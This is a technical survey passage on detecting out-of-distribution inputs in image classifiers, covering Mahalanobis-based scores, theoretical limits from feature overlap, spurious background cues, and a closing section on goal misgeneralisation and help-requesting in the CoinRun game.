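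Test sets need cleaning because supposedly novel photographs often show an object from a training class. If 20% of the photographs in a test set did, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would also accept about 95% of those photographs. Its measured FPR@95 would then be 19% instead of zero, and its AUROC would be 0.9 instead of 1. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO to avoid this problem, and verified that its images contain no object from the ImageNet-1K classes.

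Cleaning the test set does not help if the network has already been trained on the novel classes. ImageNet-OOD draws its classes from ImageNet-21K, which is also a popular source of pretraining data. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy, presumably because they had been trained on the "novel" classes.

### Near and far results side by side

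In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) compared 17 scores under the OpenOOD protocol on three networks trained on ImageNet-1K: ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, which process an image as a set of patches. The table shows four of the scores, averaged over the three networks. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the FPR@95, which here is the share of novel images that the detector accepts. Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to length one before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and MahaVar adds a term to that distance.

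| Test set | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.663 / 88.7% | 0.645 / 85.0% | 0.715 / 78.5% | 0.730 / 75.9% |
| NINCO (near) | 0.810 / 75.8% | 0.780 / 73.8% | 0.856 / 62.0% | 0.869 / 59.0% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.888 / 56.9% | 0.849 / 47.9% | 0.957 / 22.2% | 0.968 / 16.1% |
| Textures (far) | 0.924 / 36.9% | 0.891 / 51.4% | 0.932 / 35.3% | 0.931 / 35.8% |
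| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.882 / 57.1% | 0.847 / 56.3% | 0.928 / 39.2% | 0.933 / 36.8% |

MahaVar has the best average of all 17 scores. It still accepted 67% of the near images, averaged over the two sets, compared with 30% of the far images.

The results on small photographs are more mixed. When a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was given images from CIFAR-10, MahaVar accepted 82.3% of them and the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 95.7%. A detector that accepted 95% of all images at random would have done about as well as the plain Mahalanobis score. The highest softmax probability, which requires no density model, accepted 80.0%.

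With CIFAR-10 as the training set, MahaVar accepted 54.8% of CIFAR-100, a near set, but 83.9% of the house numbers, a far set. "Near" and "far" describe how similar the images look to people, and the network's features don't necessarily follow the same order of similarity.

### A limit set by overlapping features

The overlap between familiar and novel features limits every score computed from them, and one can calculate the limit. Let $P$ be the distribution of features for familiar inputs and $Q$ the distribution for novel ones. Their total variation distance is

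$$d = \max_A \lvert P(A) - Q(A)\rvert,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any region $A$ of the feature space. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

A detector accepts all inputs whose features lie in some region $A$. If it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then $P(A) = 0.95$, and $Q(A)$ can be smaller by at most $d$. Hence

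$$\text{FPR@95} \ge 0.95 - d.$$

For AUROC, one can split each distribution into a shared part and a part of its own:

$$P = (1-d)\,C + d\,P', \qquad Q = (1-d)\,C + d\,Q'.$$

Draw one familiar and one novel input at random. With probability $(1-d)^2$, the features of both come from the shared part $C$. They then follow the same distribution, so any score ranks the pair correctly only half the time. Even if the score ranks every other pair correctly,

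$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-d)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + d - \tfrac{d^2}{2}.$$

For $d = 0.3$, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755, and the detector must accept at least 65% of novel inputs.

In practice $d$ is unknown, but a measured AUROC gives a lower bound for it:

$$d \ge 1 - \sqrt{2\,(1-\text{AUROC})}.$$

A score can miss information that the features contain. On ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.473 on SSB-hard, slightly worse than chance. SCALE, which rescales the same features by an amount that depends on their largest values and then computes the logits, reached 0.772. The total variation distance between the feature distributions of familiar and novel images must therefore be at least 0.32, so the features did contain some information that distinguishes the two groups.

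### Estimating how much information is missing

A density score can thus fail on a new class either because the features do not contain the difference between that class and the training classes, or because the score gives that difference too little weight. Li and colleagues tried to measure these two causes separately. They used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two sizes of ViT) and three datasets of new classes (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist).

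The best possible score can be estimated by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images and testing it on held-out images of both kinds. This classifier is called an oracle because a real detector has no novel images to learn from. On the harder sets, the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from novel ones. Even with features from the largest network tested, a transformer pretrained on a very large image collection, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect.

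A linear classifier only estimates the limit of feature-based detection, because it scores inputs along a single direction and some differences don't show up along any single direction. The paper therefore goes too far when it calls this shortfall irreducible error and concludes that no feature-based method can detect the images concerned. In the shape example, suppose the features of a new shape all lie at (0, 0), halfway between the circles and the squares. Along any direction, half of the familiar shapes are on one side of the new shape and half on the other, so the oracle's AUROC is 0.5. But the squared Mahalanobis distance from (0, 0) to either mean is 0.5·5² = 12.5, well above the threshold of 6, so the ordinary detector would flag every example of the new shape.

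Someone with novel examples could therefore reach the oracle's score, and the true limit may be higher. The gap may be small, since a linear classifier with hundreds or thousands of features has many more directions to choose from than in this example, but the experiment does not measure it.

The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs, is the clearest example of missing information. This ResNet-18 had learned its task well, classifying its three training classes with 95% accuracy. A network can separate cats from vehicles using properties that cats share with dogs, such as fur, so it doesn't need any that distinguish cats from dogs.

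Neither the overlap with the cats nor the AUROC proves that the difference is absent. Li and colleagues saw the overlap in a plot that shows only the two main directions of the features. By the inequality above, the AUROC implies only that $d$ is at least 0.04. The dogs might differ from the cats in a direction with little variance, and noise from other directions could hide that difference in the Mahalanobis score.

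### Information the score underweights

Uninformative directions can hide a large difference between novel and familiar features. Suppose the features of novel inputs are shifted by three standard deviations in one direction and have the same distribution as familiar features in all others. A Mahalanobis score that used only the informative direction would have an AUROC of 0.97 and accept 15% of novel inputs. If it also used 99 uninformative directions, each would add random variation to the squared distance. The AUROC would fall to about 0.67, and the share of novel inputs accepted would rise to about 84%. The total variation distance between novel and familiar features is 0.87 in both cases, so the added directions remove no information.

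Li and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to familiar and novel features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the ViT networks, it closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

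An engineer could not use this method directly, because it requires examples of the novel inputs. The selected directions also did not transfer to other datasets. With the smaller ViT, keeping the 32 leading directions for ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection on ImageNet-OOD but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist.

A more accurate density model does not solve the problem either. In another experiment, the group fitted one Gaussian per class to ResNet-50 features and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. As the model's fit to the familiar features worsened, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

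The group's one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A score based on the exact familiar density rates large positive and large negative values as equally novel, and its AUROC is 0.855. A score that rates larger values as more novel reaches 0.921. If the novel inputs were centred on −2 instead, the second score's AUROC would drop to 0.079 while the density score's would stay the same, so choosing the better score requires knowing where the novel inputs will be.

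Some methods guess from familiar data alone which directions matter. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring classes:

$$R(x) = \min_c D_c(x) - D_0(x),$$

where $D_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ and $D_0$ the one to the overall mean. In a direction where the classes have the same mean, the two distances contain the same contribution, and it cancels.

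In the shape example, the overall variance is 27 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, so size cancels completely. The star at (0, 1) gets 14.5 − 2 = 12.5 and stands out from an average red circle at (5, 0), which gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. But a gigantic circle at (5, 5) also gets 50 − 50.9 = −0.9. Under the ordinary Mahalanobis score, its squared distance of 50 would have stood out. The relative score reduces noise from directions unrelated to the classes, but it also removes novelty in those directions.

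Evidence on the relative score is mixed. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of ImageNet-OOD for ResNets but barely changed or worsened it for ViTs. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) found the largest gains in networks pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across 12 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the relative and ordinary scores both averaged an FPR@95 of 37.2%.

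The same study measured how well the Mahalanobis score worked with only part of the feature space. The score needed just a few high-variance directions for some networks and most of the directions for others. For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, it worked best when it relied mainly on low-variance directions, which Li and colleagues' principal component selection discards first.

### Using the distances to all classes

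MahaVar uses distances that the ordinary Mahalanobis score throws away. Kim and Yoon noticed that a familiar image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from all the others, while a novel image shows less contrast. They therefore add the variance of the distances across classes to the score:

$$S(x) = -\min_c D_c(x) + \alpha \, \mathrm{Var}_c\big[D_c(x)\big].$$

The distances $D_c$ are again squared Mahalanobis distances, computed after scaling the features to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. Suppose there are five classes and two images, each at a distance of 2 from its nearest class. The familiar image is at a distance of 20 from each of the other four classes, and the novel one is at 12. The ordinary score gives both images the same value. The variance of the five distances is 51.8 for the familiar image and 16.0 for the novel one, so with $\alpha = 0.05$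 their new scores are 0.6 and −1.2, respectively.

The geometry of neural collapse explains what the variance measures. If the class means are equally long and equally far apart, and one uses ordinary instead of Mahalanobis distances, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_c = \frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\rho(x),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $R$ the length of the class means measured from their common centre, and $\rho$ the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by those means. This is essentially the class subspace. A high variance thus means that little of the vector lies outside that subspace.

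Kim and Yoon found that $\rho$ was higher on average for familiar images than for novel ones in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes. This fits the earlier finding in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that novel inputs usually have more energy outside the class subspace. But if a new class's features lie entirely inside that subspace, the variance term can't detect that the class is new. The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on NINCO.

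Adding the term to Mahalanobis++ lowered the share of NINCO images accepted from 62.0% to 59.0%. Scaling the features to length one had made a larger difference, especially on ResNet-50, where the share fell from 94.8% to 67.4%. Neither step changes the network, so much of the plain Mahalanobis score's failure on ResNet-50 came from poor weighting.

The extra term did not help everywhere. It raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that the CIFAR-100 network accepted, from 82.1% to 82.3%. It also depends on some knowledge of novel inputs. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ using validation images from OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, so the results on those two sets are less independent than the rest.

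### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that scores based on logits work because they respond to the absence of familiar features, not to anything new in the image. For example, a network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes has features for fur and wheels but none for spouts. A photograph of a teapot activates few of these features, so its logits are low and the image is flagged as possibly new. A dog activates many of the same features as a cat, so it is accepted as familiar.

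If the hypothesis is right, new classes that resemble the training classes are hard to detect because so much about them is familiar. The hypothesis also predicts that a novel object will go unnoticed when a familiar one appears next to it. Dietterich and Guyer supported the hypothesis with results from earlier papers and their own experiments. Part of the evidence is that images of unseen classes tend to activate the learned features more weakly, so their feature vectors are shorter.

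Kim and Yoon's comparison happens to test how general this is. One of their scores, NCI, measures the angle between an image's features and the weights of the predicted class. A second version also uses the length of the feature vector. On ResNet-50, including the length cut the share of images accepted from 77.8% to 69.0% for NINCO and from 46.8% to 20.5% for iNaturalist. On Swin-B and ViT-B, it lowered the NINCO figure by less than half a percentage point. For both CIFAR networks, giving the length zero weight worked best on the validation data.

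Short feature vectors are therefore a useful sign of novelty in some networks and almost useless in others, perhaps partly because only some networks have features that can be negative. ResNet-50's features can't be, so a short vector means that little was activated. Transformer features can have either sign, and their length has no such simple meaning.

Another method, ReAct, provides evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, that novel images only leave familiar features inactive. ReAct caps unusually high activations before computing the logits, because novel images often produce extreme ones. On ResNet-50, adding the cap to the energy score, a smooth version of the largest logit, lowered the share of NINCO images accepted from 77.6% to 70.4%. Novel images thus also drive some features to abnormal values, which can raise a logit-based score as if they were strong evidence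 of a training class. A density score penalises deviations in both directions, so the same values can count as a sign of novelty.

Li and colleagues trained a small network only on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. In their experiments with ImageNet networks, logit-based scores were close to chance on the "striped" class of Textures. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this result because several ImageNet classes, such as zebras and tigers, have stripes, but the experiment did not identify which features were responsible.

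### How much depends on the network

The results so far come from a few networks. Janiak and colleagues applied the same Mahalanobis score to 12 transformers and averaged FPR@95 over OpenOOD's two near and three far datasets. The average ranged from 25.3% for a large ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K to 45.7% for a smaller one trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Classification accuracy did not reliably predict detection performance, since networks whose accuracy differed by more than 10 points could detect novel images about equally well.

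To explain the differences, the group looked for properties of the familiar features that predict detection. One is local dimensionality $m$, which estimates how many directions the features vary in around a typical point. The other is the slope $s$ of the within-class variances. To calculate it, the group ranked the variances from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means a few directions contain most of the variation. Across networks, a lower product $m\lvert s\rvert$ correlated with better detection.

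The group also used this product to adjust the features without any novel examples. They replaced each feature vector $z$ with

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}},$$

so that $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\beta = 1$ scales it to length one, as Mahalanobis++ does. For each network, they computed $m\lvert s\rvert$ at many values of $\beta$ and chose the most pronounced turning point.

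That turning point is usually a maximum, even though networks with a low product tend to have better detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across networks need not hold when choosing the best setting for a single network, but this leaves the selection rule without a clear justification. The chosen $\beta$ also gave only a small gain, with an average FPR@95 of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for $\beta = 1$ and 37.2% for the original features. It beat both fixed settings on 7 of the 12 networks. The best and worst networks differed by about 20 points, roughly ten times the average gain over the original features.

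Kim and Yoon's separate results for NINCO show how much near-distribution detection depends on the network, which these averages can't show because they mix near and far sets. The plain Mahalanobis score accepted 57.8% of NINCO's images on ViT-B, 68.7% on Swin-B and 94.8% on ResNet-50. With MahaVar, the figures were 58.0%, 55.2% and 63.9%. Better weighting removed most of the difference between the networks, but none of the 17 scores accepted fewer than 55% of the images on any network.

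It is still unclear how much of that remainder is due to missing information. On Swin-B, MahaVar's AUROC of 0.888 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.52. A distance of 0.52 would allow a score to accept as few as 43% of the images. The true distance may be larger, and a score could then accept even fewer.

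## New inputs that keep a misleading training cue

An input from a new class can have familiar features even if it looks nothing like the training classes. This happens when a network classifies its training images by a spurious cue, a property that correlates with the label but does not define it, and the new input has the same cue.

Suppose the engineer photographed every training circle on a striped mat and every training square on a plain one. A network can then label all the pictures correctly from the mat alone. If it does, the first feature is positive for stripes and negative for a plain surface, and the outline affects neither feature. The red circles still lie around (5, 0) and the red squares around (−5, 0). A red star on the striped mat gets the features (5, 1) and a Mahalanobis score of −2, so the detector accepts it as familiar. With the earlier feature map, which kept the outline,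 the star scored −14.5 and the detector flagged it.

A star on a wooden table has neither mat behind it, so its first feature might be close to 0. The detector would then flag it because of the table rather than the star's outline.

### Novel inputs with and without the cue

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) introduced a test that treats novel inputs with a misleading training cue separately from those without one. They describe an image as a combination of defining features, such as a bird's beak and claws, and environmental features, such as the water behind it. A novel input lacks the defining features of every training class, but it may still have an environment from the training data. For a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, a boat on a lake is a novel input with the cue, and a cat in a living room is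 one without it.

Near-distribution benchmarks mostly use classes related to the training classes. A boat has little in common with a duck, so these benchmarks can miss this kind of failure.

### Waterbirds, faces and coloured digits

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so researchers can choose how often the background matches the bird. The correlation $r$ is the share of waterbirds that appear on water, which equals the share of landbirds that appear on land. Ming and colleagues started with a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained it on versions with $r$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For new inputs that keep the cue, they used land and water scenes without the training birds, taken from Places, which also supplied the backgrounds. The inputs without the cue were house numbers and images from iSUN and LSUN, which are mostly other scenes.

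The table shows the share of novel images that the energy score accepted at the 95% threshold, with the standard deviation over four training runs.

| Novel images | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0.7 | $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes (with cue) | 59.9% ± 12.4 | 74.2% ± 13.1 | 74.4% ± 12.5 |
| iSUN (without cue) | 19.7% ± 10.7 | 43.2% ± 12.5 | 57.4% ± 15.5 |
| LSUN (without cue) | 22.6% ± 12.1 | 43.3% ± 16.7 | 52.7% ± 13.7 |
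| House numbers (without cue) | 15.3% ± 5.1 | 25.5% ± 8.1 | 43.9% ± 23.8 |

For scenes that carry the cue, the total increase is 14.5 points, almost all of it between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. The runs differ so much that the standard error of this increase is about 9 points, and with four runs per setting, the increase could be due to chance.

Ming and colleagues found clearer evidence with a simpler task. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones on coloured backgrounds, then tested it on other digits with the same backgrounds. The energy score accepted 5.4% of the new digits as familiar when colour and digit were unrelated in training, 13.5% when the correlation was moderate, and 30.5% when it was strong. The increase from 5.4% to 13.5% was several times larger than the spread between runs.

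The misleading correlation is also only part of the problem in the Waterbirds results. At $r$ = 0.5 the background provides no information about the bird, yet the detector still accepted 59.9% of the empty scenes. A stronger correlation hurt detection of cue-free images even more, raising the average share accepted from 19.2% to 51.3%. Perhaps a network that has learned to respond strongly to land and water also responds strongly to other scenes.

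The networks' labels are more direct evidence that the networks used the cue. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

The cue can also be a person's gender. Ming and colleagues trained networks to recognise grey hair in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. In their training set, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men, and 82.9% of the others were women. They then tested the networks on new images of bald men, who have the cue but no hair colour. The networks classified 86.5% of these images as grey-haired, and 71.3% (± 4.1) counted as familiar under the energy score, compared with 13.9% of images without the cue. When the group weakened the correlation between gender and grey hair from about 0.8 to 0.7, the share of bald men counted as familiar was still 70.2%.

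### Density scores on the same images

Ming and colleagues also compared several scores on the same networks. The Gram score in the table checks whether correlations between features at several layers stay within the range seen in training. Each cell gives the share of novel images accepted, first with the cue and then without it.

| Score | Waterbirds, $r$ = 0.7 | CelebA, $r$ ≈ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
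| Highest softmax probability | 74.7% / 47.5% | 83.7% / 22.6% |
| Energy | 74.2% / 37.4% | 71.3% / 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% / 0.8% | 78.8% / 2.3% |
| Gram | 58.3% / 0.7% | 81.2% / 3.1% |

On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score missed fewer than one in a hundred cue-free images (house numbers and indoor scenes) but more than two thirds of the scenes with a familiar background. Testing it only on the cue-free images would make it look almost perfect.

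However, the features still contained some information about the absence of birds. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.827 on the scenes with the misleading cue, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.41 between familiar and novel features. In a plot of the CelebA features, the bald men fell between the two hair-colour clusters, and only some of them overlapped with the clusters.

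Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that Ming and colleagues got these Mahalanobis results by combining features from all layers, which requires examples of novel inputs for tuning. When Zhang and Ranganath used only the layer before the output, the Mahalanobis score changed little with the strength of the correlation but performed poorly at every strength. On Waterbirds it could do worse than scores computed from the outputs.

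They attribute this to the features containing information about both the bird and the background, however strongly the two are correlated. A novel image with a familiar background has ordinary values in many feature directions. These can mask the effect of the missing bird on the score from a fitted Gaussian, as in the earlier calculation with 99 uninformative directions.

### What the spurious-cue theorem proves

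Ming and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about a two-class problem. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the probability that it is 1 is $\eta$. The defining features $v$ and the cue features $u$ follow Gaussian distributions,

$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_v,\ \sigma_v^2 I), \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The values $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are always the same, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment $e$, such as the region where someone took the photographs.

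One might hope that a classifier trained on several environments would drop the cue, because the cue's relation to the label varies. The first step of the argument shows that this need not happen. If there are no more environments than cue features, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, then there is a direction $p$ of length one for which

$$\frac{p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta > 0 \quad \text{in every environment.}$$

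The combination $p^\top u$ should therefore have the same weight in the classifier in every environment. Training for rules that work equally well in all environments gives no basis for rejecting it.

Now take a classifier that uses $v$ and $p^\top u$, and a novel input whose defining features are perpendicular to $\mu_v$, so that they favour neither class. The classifier's probability for class 1 is

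$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-2\beta\, p^\top u - \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}.$$

The confidence depends only on the cue and can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on $p^\top u$. With equally common classes, $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, the confidence is 99% when $p^\top u = 2.3$. This value is not extreme, because $p^\top u$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 among familiar inputs of class 1.

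But the theorem is about the classifier's confidence, and a density score can still detect the same input. Suppose there is a single defining feature, with class means at 3 and −3 and a standard deviation of 1. The novel input has the value 0 on that feature, so its squared distance to the mean of class 1 is 3² + 1.3² = 10.7, which exceeds the limit of 6. If the class means were 1 and −1, the squared distance would be only 2.7, and the density score would miss the input.

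Another lemma in the paper, based on earlier work, is closer to the example of the star on the striped mat. If the cue separates the classes better than the defining features do, which for equally common classes means $\beta\sigma_e > \lVert\mu_v\rVert/\sigma_v$, a classifier that uses only the cue makes fewer errors than one that uses only the defining features. A feature map that keeps only the cue gives novel inputs with ordinary cue values the same distribution of features as familiar inputs, so no score based on those features can separate them. Both results show only that such classifiers exist, and experiments are needed to determine whether training finds one.

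### Features from a network that never learned the cue

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 11 existing scores on five datasets with new inputs that keep a misleading training cue. They mainly used features from a pretrained ResNet-50, without training it further on these datasets. They also introduced their own score, SPROD, which gives each class several prototypes and measures an input's distance to the nearest one.

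To find the prototypes, SPROD first averages the features of each class and assigns every training image to the nearest average. Images assigned to the wrong class, such as waterbirds on land, probably have the other class's cue, so they get separate prototypes. SPROD then reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its class and recomputes the averages.

The table gives the share of novel images accepted by four of the scores.

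| Dataset | Novel images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Scenes without the training birds | 87.9% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| CelebA | Bald men | 98.7% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | Street or country scenes without a car | 97.3% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | Two withheld animal classes | 83.8% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
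| Spurious ImageNet | Cues such as bird feeders, without the class object | 74.1% | 90.5% | 70.4% | 58.0% |

On Waterbirds, a plain nearest-neighbour score accepted only 4.8% of the scenes. Ming and colleagues' detectors had accepted most of them, but they used a different network and different scores, so Zohrabi and colleagues compared the same networks with and without further training on Waterbirds. This training generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on features. Training on the labels seems to have removed or weakened differences that the pretrained features contained, as in the earlier comparison with DINOv2.

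Pretrained features did not help with CelebA, where every score accepted over 90% of the bald men. The classes in this version are "blond" and "not blond", and a bald man arguably belongs to the second. If so, part of the failure comes from the test rather than the detectors.

The softmax score did worse than chance on UrbanCars, with an AUROC of 0.385. A city car in the countryside gives the classifier conflicting evidence, which lowers its confidence. A country scene without a car has no such conflict, so the classifier can be more confident about that scene than about the city car.

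### Training against the cue

Training several networks does not necessarily reveal a misleading cue, because they may all learn it. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022), Şimşek, Hall and Sagun trained ten networks per architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Images that the networks gave the same wrong label often contained a cue for another class, such as sea behind a plane, a background typical of ships. The images all belonged to classes the networks had been trained on, so the study does not directly measure how well disagreement between networks detects new classes.

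Another approach is to train the network to stop using the cue. Ming and colleagues tried five methods designed to find rules that hold across environments. On Waterbirds with $r$ = 0.7, the energy score then accepted 70.8% to 73.8% of the cue-carrying scenes, compared with 74.2% after ordinary training. These differences are much smaller than the spread between runs. They took the result as support for their theorem.

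Zhang and Ranganath argue that the methods failed because the experiment put all the water images in one environment and all the land images in another. The background never changed within an environment, so nothing in the data showed that its relation to the label could change. One of the methods also forced the features to be independent of the background while the background still predicted the label. This also penalises information about the bird, because birds and backgrounds are correlated.

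Their own method first removes the correlation by giving each training image a weight:

$$w(y,b) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid b)},$$

where $y$ is the label and $b$ the background. If both classes are equally common and $r$ = 0.9, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The two groups then contribute equally to the loss, and the network can no longer lower its loss by guessing the bird from the background alone.

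The weights come from Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They proved that, under certain conditions, a classifier trained this way never does worse than guessing from the overall label frequencies, no matter how the relation between label and background changes.

For density scores, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty on the information that the features and the label together provide about the background:

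$$\mathcal{L}_w + \lambda\, I_w\big(b;\ (\phi(x), y)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_w$ is the weighted classification loss, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $I_w$ is the mutual information in the reweighted data. Including the label matters because features can be independent of the background overall but still reveal it within each class.

On Waterbirds with $r$ = 0.7, weighting raised the AUROC of the energy score on cue-carrying scenes from 0.821 to 0.869. The gain is just over twice its standard error, with four runs for each method. For the Mahalanobis score, weighting and the penalty together generally helped, but not on coloured digits. On CelebA at a correlation of 0.9, the results varied too much between runs to tell whether they helped.

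The engineer has to know the cue in advance but does not need a background label for every image. Zhang and Ranganath got similar Waterbirds results when they used the outer border of each image as a stand-in for its background.

Later methods change the images instead of reweighting them. BackMix, as Zohrabi and colleagues describe it, estimates where the object is and replaces patches of the background with patches from other images, but keeps the label. NsED splits each image into one part that contains mostly shapes and another that contains mostly style, then mixes the styles of different images. With the energy score on Waterbirds, BackMix has a published AUROC of 0.806, and 81.7% of the cue-carrying images passed as familiar. These results are no better than Ming and colleagues' result for ordinary training, although the two experiments used different networks.

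### New backgrounds that the network no longer registers

If training makes a feature map fully invariant to backgrounds, a duck on a lake and the same duck on a lava field get identical features and therefore identical scores. A familiar background is then less likely to mislead a detector that uses these features, but the detector also cannot flag an unfamiliar background.

Whether this is a loss depends on the task. Zhang and Ranganath want to detect new kinds of objects, and give the example of a factory that needs to find defective products, not working products in new settings. A hospital may want to detect new settings too. Puli and colleagues trained networks to recognise pneumonia in X-rays and treated everything outside the lungs as a nuisance. A network that fully ignored those areas could not detect a new kind of scanner if the only sign of it were a marking at the edge of the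 image.

In practice the loss may be smaller, because the penalty acts only on backgrounds in the training data. A network that treats lakes and forests alike may still respond to lava. Zhang and Ranganath found that even for training backgrounds, the penalty removed only some of the background information from the features.

They also report that their methods generally detected cue-free inputs at least as well as ordinary training did. But for Waterbirds and CelebA, these inputs were images of house numbers, which differ from the training images in both object and background. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the detector would flag a known bird in a new place.

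### An agent that runs past the coin

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also rely on a misleading cue. It learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and its network computes features of what it observes before it chooses one. If some property of the training environment always occurs with the reward, the agent can learn to pursue that property instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

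The standard example is CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. Many agents ran past it to the wall.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. They trained one agent on the original levels with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and another on levels with randomly placed coins. The second agent served as the mentor, choosing the first agent's next action whenever the first asked for help. They ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels with moved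 coins, and compared how often the agent got the coin when it had help on the same share of steps.

Five of the signals came from the agent's action probabilities. One triggered a request for help when the highest probability fell below a threshold, and another when the entropy of the probabilities rose above a threshold. The agent did better with each of the five than without help, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level.

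Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the signal's values in training. In the changed levels, a threshold at the $p$-th percentile produced requests at very nearly $p$% of the steps, so the agent's action probabilities were overall about as uncertain with moved coins as they had been in training.

The group then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores each input by its distance from that point. They applied it both to the game's images and to the features in the agent's last layer before the output. Both versions beat the action-based signals, though the image version did so only narrowly, perhaps because the coin covers very few pixels. With the agent's features, requests came throughout the level but showed no connection to the coin.

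Asking for help at random worked about as well as using the anomaly detectors and clearly better than using the action-based signals. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor often steps in before the agent has passed the coin. The anomaly detectors may therefore have worked because of the amount and spread of the help, rather than because they detected anything unusual.

### Whether the agent's features contain the coin

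To find out how much better a request strategy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks directly on the levels with moved coins to decide at each step whether the agent or the mentor should act. One network received the game's image, and the other received the first agent's features. Both did far better than every earlier method and also outperformed the mentor playing alone.

The two networks learned different strategies. The network with access to the image requested help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network with the agent's features requested help at 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. Most of its requests came near ledges. Coins were often on ledges in these levels, so help with a jump could lead the agent to the coin even if the features contained no information about the coin.

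Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because the second network was trained to get rewards, not to find the coin. Asking for help near ledges already worked well, so the network may not have learned to use a faint coin signal even if there was one. A more direct test would be to train one classifier on the agent's features and another on the image to predict whether a coin is on the screen, then compare their accuracy.

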